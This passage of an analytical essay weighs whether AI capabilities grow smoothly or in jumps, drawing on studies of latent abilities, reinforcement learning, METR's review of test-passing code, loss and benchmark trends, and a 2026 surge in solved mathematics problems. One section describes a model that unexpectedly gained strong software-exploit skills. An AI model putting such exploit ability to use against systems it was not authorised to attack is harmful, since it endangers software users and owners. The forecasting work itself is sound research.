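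Some ideas have saved computing power by a larger factor at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, when it appeared, and 352-fold at the scale of 2023.

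Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in computing power for notable models. At that rate, finding the transformer in 2017 was worth about 3.1 years of growth. Finding it six years later, in 2023, would have been worth about 4.2 years, only about a third more. These figures are rough, because the two estimates define the transformer slightly differently and the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

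Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested had multipliers that stayed about the same at every scale, and the combined gain from these was less than 10-fold. But the exceptions are hard to spot early, because small-scale experiments show them at their weakest. An idea could even make small models worse and large ones better. The transformer was easier to spot, since a 7.9-fold advantage is large enough for anyone to notice.

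### Step-by-step prompting

Developers can overlook better ways of using an existing model as well as new designs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, recounts that in 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to their questions and got better answers on many benchmarks. The accuracy of one OpenAI model rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of harder school problems.

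Adding the sentence did not change the model's parameters, so its skill at these problems was largely latent. The method worked only on sufficiently large models, so it is another complement to computing power.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the value of many such improvements by how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same benefit. For example, Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing power in training. On those benchmarks, the tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power.

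On many benchmarks, step-by-step prompting improved performance as much as a more than 9-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Those that required extra training typically added less than 1% to the training cost, though some made the model much more expensive to run.

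If computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, a 5-fold gain equals 1.1 years of growth and a 20-fold gain equals 2.1 years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 10-fold, or 1.6 years, for the later move to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The largest gain in the 2023 survey was for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human instructions and preferences. It improved more than 3,900-fold at following instructions, equal to about six years of growth, but did not improve on many other language tests.

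So latent abilities have produced jumps on particular tasks, but most were well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The estimates are also uncertain, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and often could only calculate a minimum. But training methods were improving along with computing power, so total progress was faster than 4.1-fold a year and each gain was worth fewer years than these figures suggest.

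Developers soon built step-by-step reasoning into their models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much users still gain by prompting for it in Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On mathematics problems, the gain over asking for only the final answer was just 2.7 percentage points. But the model wrote long answers to 79% of the requests for only a final answer, often including the reasoning it was supposed to leave out. When the researchers began these answers themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, the gain from step-by-step prompting was 16.0 points.

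The ability is still valuable but no longer latent. This history fits Christiano's picture fairly well, because developers quickly adopted a simple and powerful improvement once they knew about it. But nobody had designed the large models of 2022 with this ability in mind, which supports Ngo's point that developers can build something valuable before they know how to use it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

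Reasoning models raise the same issue on a larger scale. Developers make them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If this mostly brings out abilities the model already has, pretraining may be building up an overhang of unused abilities that better methods could draw out.

Researchers test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will usually look incapable of solving it, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning clearly helped when models had one attempt. On mathematics benchmarks, however, the original models caught up with and then overtook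 the trained ones when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 of the school problems that were hardest for it. For 24 of those problems, the reasoning was sound in at least one attempt.

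In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They looked for the smallest change that would reproduce this gain. As the original model wrote its answers, they used the trained model's preferred next token whenever the two models' preferences differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, apparently because the trained model always opened its answers that way before working through the problem at length.

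The result for "Alright" is strong evidence of a latent ability, because one word can't contain much mathematics. The 4% is weaker evidence, because the trained model chose those tokens and each one affected everything the original model wrote after it. When Zhang and colleagues used the original model's preferred token at the same points, most of the additional benefit disappeared.

#### Cases where training adds something

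Other experiments have produced abilities that the original model effectively lacked. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a kind of puzzle, so that no model could have learned the solutions in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, their model failed all 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help, because there were no successes to reinforce.

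They then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed, and later only for complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, much as EQU arrived suddenly in Avida despite the rewards for simpler operations. Training was optimising this success rate, so the jump is an example of what Christiano conceded about single training runs.

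*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect. When trained with partial credit, a model went from producing the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time to nearly 50%, while training without partial credit failed.

The gains are usually smaller on more realistic tasks. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching for information. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the model could solve 81 within 64 attempts after training, up from 77. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger difference in writing formal descriptions of what programs should do. Of 300 problems, the model could solve 33 within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. The gap was still narrowing as the number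 of attempts grew, so the ability to solve some of those 33 may also have been latent before training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a solution as a series of steps, which makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts have a 0.02% chance of revealing the ability. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem on 12% of single attempts. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the ability would look new to a tester. Whether an ability counts as "latent" or "new" therefore depends partly on how many attempts the tester is willing to make.

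Timing may also matter. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts grew early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising.

This evidence makes an overhang more plausible but also easier to detect. If a program can check the answers, anyone willing to pay for 256 attempts can get much of the later model's ability early. This is the expensive first version that Christiano's argument requires. Repeated attempts are much less useful when nobody can easily recognise a correct answer, or when a mistake can't be undone. In these cases, a latent ability could stay out of reach until a new training method made it reliable.

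### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Reinforcement learning and most benchmarks need something that a program can check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with people who maintain real software to investigate whether such checks are a good proxy for the usefulness of code.

In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI system tries to fix a problem in an existing program, and automated tests check the result. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review 296 code changes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for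 inconsistent judgement.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, unlike most human programmers, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. People can also make up for abilities that an AI system lacks, as Ngo points out. For example, a maintainer can tidy up a working change. But the gap was about as large when METR also counted changes that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the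 rejected changes needed more than finishing touches.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, and such tests may reject other good ones. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found one case where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

A gap between the proxy and usefulness does not by itself produce a jump. If maintainers always accepted half of the changes that passed the tests, acceptance would rise as smoothly as the test score. Acceptance could jump if developers raised the test score for years and then removed most of the other defects at once. METR's comparison of successive models shows a small example of uneven progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality,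 while the acceptance rate hardly rose. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mainly improved code quality.

On average, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR considers this weak evidence of a growing gap. The difference was much smaller among models that were the best available when released, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the test score.

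### Hacking skills that Anthropic did not train for

Developers also find abilities they were not aiming for. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills. They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

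Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Only a month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

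The improvement looks less dramatic on a test with more levels of success. Anthropic had both models try to crash about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes from 1 to 5 by severity. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. But at the highest level, where the attacker takes complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten.

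As with GPT-3's arithmetic, all-or-nothing scoring probably explains part of the difference between the two tests, because an exploit works only if every step does. But attackers and defenders care about complete exploits.

If Anthropic's account is right, exploit-writing was a by-product of training, and Christiano's fourth premise allows for its rapid rise. Outsiders can't easily check that account, and training a model to write and repair code already teaches it many of the skills an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. The case therefore looks more like steady training that carried a closely related ability past a threshold than like a neglected ability that developers suddenly began selecting for.

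This seriously limits how much Christiano's argument can reassure us, because even if usefulness improves smoothly, a dangerous ability that depends on the same skills may not. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked AI systems' hacking skills since 2023. It described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Anthropic's comparison of two models can't show how many years of progress the step represented, because that would require running the same tests on a longer series of earlier models.

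## Trends in frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

Telling a jump from a steep trend requires a long series of models measured in the same way. Three such series exist for frontier models, the most capable at a given time: pretraining loss, an index of benchmark scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, and METR's estimate of how long a task a model can complete. Laboratories try hard to improve all three measures, directly or through the tests behind them, so Christiano's fourth premise implies that the measures should have improved smoothly. But all three have changed pace since 2022, and the index and METR's estimate also appear to have jumped.

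### How the three measures work

OpenAI measures pretraining loss on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of the training text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are averages per token in natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%, a small gap for two models so different in ability.

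The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, because any single benchmark is too hard for early models or too easy for later ones. Indices of this kind assign each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

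Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. Epoch AI rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ. The size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so two gains of 15 points need not be equal improvements.

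METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself may finish much sooner. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, and suspected from only six models that progress had sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update confirmed this. Among more recent models, horizons doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly 10-fold a year.

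The change of slope is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

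The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so their time horizons probably exaggerate progress in those years. Correcting for this would make the later speed-up look larger.

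### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
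|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One trend for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of slope, without a jump |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
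| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always match past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data only, predicted the later scores, then added the next observation and repeated. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. The main test was the average size of the errors over the following six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would have changed which curve performed best.

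The reasoning split gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three measures, reasoning models jumped above the old trend line and then improved about two to three times as fast. The result held whether Epoch AI used only record-breaking models, all the main releases from three laboratories, or daily estimates of the best available score. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the present growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

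The reasoning split had an advantage over the alternatives because Epoch AI knew by 2026 that reasoning models needed a separate trend line. A forecaster in early 2024 could only have extended the old line. The test shows that a jump followed by faster growth describes the record well, but not that anyone could have predicted the jump from the earlier scores.

### Why the targeted abilities sped up

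This reverses the pattern that Christiano's argument suggests, in which a metric that developers target improves steadily while a neglected ability jumps. The three measures that jumped consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which laboratories have explicitly tried to improve. Progress on WeirdML continued at its old pace. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

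The contrast rests on little data. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a real change. The other three measures test similar skills, so they are not fully independent. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could be a measurement error common to both, since people design benchmarks in response to what models can do. Such an error would not easily explain why the faster growth coincided with a new kind of model.

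If the contrast is real, the most likely reason is that developers began to optimise models much harder for mathematics and programming. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting mathematical text, so problem-solving skill was largely a by-product, whereas reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. In the terms of Lande's equation, the selection gradient on these abilities rose, which would make them improve faster.

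Christiano's second premise is that evolution can suddenly begin to select for an ability it had neglected, and he expected nothing analogous in AI projects. The spread of reinforcement learning looks like a mild case of such a shift, and it changed the record of the whole industry as well as of single training runs. The case was mild because laboratories had already compared their finished models on mathematics and programming for years. Epoch AI also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of two other changes in the same few months, when models began to write out long chains of reasoning and developers let them use more computing power on each question.

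Mathematics and programming came first partly because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that work without such checks may not have sped up in the same way.

### OpenAI's loss record

Language-model developers have optimised pretraining loss from the start, so it should be a fairer test of Christiano's premise if benchmarks jumped because developers turned to them late. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that the intelligence of AI systems comes mainly from training better predictors of text, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence.

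In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026 to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

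Progress before the bend was also uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The pace of 2026 may be only about twice as fast as the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, if that earlier step took a full year. The record looks more like a rapid fall, a long plateau and another rapid fall than a trend that suddenly steepened.

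GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, interrupts the plateau with a loss of about 0.876. Two months later OpenAI released o3, whose loss was about 0.902. So for part of the plateau, OpenAI could train a model with a lower loss but chose to base its products on one with a higher loss. OpenAI released the models it thought worth selling, so their losses may not be the lowest it could reach.

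Mowshowitz also mentions two reasons to doubt the figures. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. The tokenisation change could distort the start of the plateau, but it happened too early to explain the fall in 2026.

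#### Delayed research and unused computing power

Scaling laws predict that loss will fall more slowly over time if computing power grows at a constant rate. On any power law, for loss to fall seven times as fast, effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) must grow at least seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If it had been growing 4-fold a year, it would now have to grow 4⁷-fold, or about 16,000-fold, which is not credible. If it is now growing 50-fold a year, it was growing only about 1.7-fold before, so the plateau needs explaining as much as the fall.

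gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no new source of progress. OpenAI, by this account, failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company had also built up an overhang of computing power in the meantime, and used it in a few successively larger training runs over the next five or six months. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so the timing fits if the runs overlapped. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticised METR for leaving it out.

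The account gw gives is plausible, but it is awkward for Christiano's argument that optimised metrics improve smoothly. Pretraining loss is the clearest example of an optimised metric in AI, and OpenAI is one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, yet its models' loss barely changed for years and then fell quickly. This is consistent with Ngo's argument about overhangs. A fall that continued at the same rate after the overhang ran out would count against gw's account. Pachocki wrote that something like this could happen, with fundamental advances in pretraining conceivably arriving in an avalanche as soon as 2027.

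Competition between laboratories could still make progress smoother for customers than it was inside OpenAI. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows Anthropic's loss falling over the same period. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies test on different text, so the levels of their curves aren't comparable. But the difference in shape supports gw, since a plateau at OpenAI alone suggests a problem there, not a general obstacle.

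### Large gains in ability at the same loss

OpenAI's ability kept improving while its loss plateaued. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post that compare OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
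| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. That is more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so leaves this loss unchanged. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either model but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss as one another, but score 130, 133 and 140.

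The gain from GPT-4o to o3 does not prove that reinforcement learning created new abilities, because the experiments with repeated attempts suggest that some of them may have been latent in the pretrained model. If so, Pachocki is right that pretraining supplies the intelligence, but the loss is still a poor guide to how much of it a finished model can use. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

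Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the separation for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the ECI rose over time at 52% of the rate of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same for loss measured on code, web pages or other text. So roughly half of the progress in these models came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading laboratories. It may overstate how much they can gain without better pretraining, because developers of open models can train on the answers of stronger closed models.

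#### Faster loss without a matching break in ability

In 2024, capabilities began improving faster while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In 2026 the loss fell suddenly, but Techkoll reports that the ECI and METR's own capability index show no matching break in trend. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that the balance between these two kinds of progress has changed over time at OpenAI. Both indices let models write at length, so better use of long answers can raise the scores while the loss stays the same.

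Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, 13 from better use of long answers and 2 from pretraining. If the gain from long answers then falls to 5 points a year and the gain from pretraining grows to 10, the index still rises by 15, and the total alone doesn't show that pretraining now contributes five times as much. The total is smooth for the same reason that the loss on 500 parity problems was smooth. METR calls its explanation a hypothesis and gave it less review than its usual reports.

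The indices may also have become too insensitive to show a recent acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. This makes the newest part of the curve, which matters most here, the least certain.

The separation affects Pachocki's proposal, made along with the figures, that laboratories agree on common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan replied that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers could spend the wait finding better training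 methods. Such a limit would hold one metric steady while unused ideas accumulated, so lifting the limit could itself produce a jump.

### Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025

Anthropic's models have also been improving faster, and the cause matters for forecasts. METR examined the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought that AI systems helping with the research probably drove much of the speed-up, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. If METR is right, the feedback that Yudkowsky and Pope described has begun, but it is weak enough that the rate of progress has roughly doubled without running away.

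Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) lists some signs of other causes. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not begun to grow faster. But of the 11 Anthropic researchers it quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it did not involve AI.

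nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, gives a simpler account after breaking the ECI down by laboratory. The industry's speed-up of 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models improved about twice as fast from then on and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. They did so in late 2025, by about the same factor, and then caught up. So each laboratory sped up once, and the industry's pace has not doubled twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause from OpenAI's, when both could be the result of training reasoning models on a large scale.

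A frontier can hide a speed-up at one laboratory because it includes only the best score at any given time. Suppose the leading laboratory's best model scores 100 and its scores rise by 10 points a year, while a rival at 95 speeds up from 10 points a year to 20. The frontier steepens only when the rival takes the lead, six months after its speed-up. If the rival had started much further behind, its speed-up might not have affected the frontier for years.

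nostalgebraist's account is attractive because one cause covers both cases, but it can't be complete. Reinforcement learning does not lower the pretraining loss, and METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. Something must have improved in pretraining too. The gain of seven points between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet at almost the same loss also suggests that Anthropic was already benefiting from later training by early 2025. A defender could answer that these early gains were small compared with what came once Anthropic scaled the method up.

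If the speed-up comes from reinforcement learning, it should fade when laboratories can no longer raise the share of computing power they use for that training, and dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. If the speed-up comes from AI assistance, it should persist, grow as the assistants improve, and appear a second time at OpenAI. The next year of data would be hard to interpret if both causes are at work, which is possible.

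### Jumps and changes of slope

The clearest jump is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's AECI score rose by 15.5 points in the seven months between the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December. How far ahead of trend this put o1 depends on OpenAI's earlier rate of progress. dprkay puts Anthropic's current pace at about 29 points a year, which with METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI's rate before its own speed-up was a little lower than Anthropic's. At 15 points a year, o1 was about five months ahead of trend, and at half that rate it was about a year and a half ahead. Both figures are far below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in other technologies.

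A second jump may have come with Anthropic's Mythos models, which were unexpectedly good at hacking. METR described a change in slope at Anthropic and argued against a jump alone. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep fits about as well. Each score has a large uncertainty, and Mythos models are bigger than the Opus models before them, so the data are not enough to determine which description is better.

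In METR's fits, the faster doubling of time horizons since 2024, Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 and the fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 are changes of slope. A temporary change of slope has the same lasting effect as a jump. If the rate of progress doubles for one year and then returns to its old level, the field stays one year ahead of its old trend. A comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted this for METR's measure, arguing that the computing power spent on reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with that spent on pretraining, that this could happen only once, and that it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total.

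After one year at 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic is about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend. OpenAI's loss gained more: on METR's central estimate, it was about four and a half years ahead of the earlier trend by November 2026, nine months after the bend. The lead would be much smaller if the plateau was a delay rather than the natural rate of progress. The record is also short, as even the four-and-a-half-year estimate compares the latest models with a trend that began only in 2022.

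## Whether AI's usefulness has grown smoothly

Christiano's prediction is about usefulness, and benchmark scores and pretraining loss are only proxies for it. What AI has accomplished is a more direct test. By late 2026 its achievements in mathematics had grown very abruptly, while its effect on the economy as a whole was still hard to see.

### A burst of solved problems

In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged such systems to be at about the level of a contest problem. *The month AI conquered math*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, says this view was obsolete by May. In June, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett,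 2026).

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. Gowers (2026) reasoned in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because, given its speed, it would then have produced many more results. Two months later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in a single day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

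To measure the burst, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's success was not limited to finding counterexamples.

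The old rate was less than one solution a year (fewer than 32 in 34 years), so the six months brought over 33 years' more progress than the old trend would have. This is a jump in yearly data, though monthly data may show something more like a sharp increase in slope. The new pace can't last, because at most 68 of the 100 problems remain, and at that pace they would run out in little more than a year. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard it is or what a solution is worth.

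#### How steady improvement can produce a burst

The number of problems AI solves could jump even if its mathematical ability rose steadily. Suppose the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve centred on 100, with about two-thirds between 95 and 105. An AI system solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability, which rises by 5 points every six months.

| AI's ability | Problems solved so far | Newly solved |
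|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | |
| 90 | 2 | 2 |
| 95 | 16 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 |
| 105 | 84 | 34 |
| 110 | 98 | 14 |

If the difficulties were five times as spread out, the same improvement would solve only seven or eight problems every six months.

Famous open problems probably are bunched like this, at least at the easy end. Mathematicians have already solved the ones within their reach, so the easiest that remain are near the limit of human ability. A system that improves steadily will solve almost none of them before it passes that limit, and many soon after. The burst is therefore good evidence that AI overtook the best mathematicians at this kind of work in 2026, but weak evidence that its underlying ability jumped. That ability was not improving at a constant rate, though, as Epoch AI had found that progress on its mathematics index was faster after reasoning models arrived.

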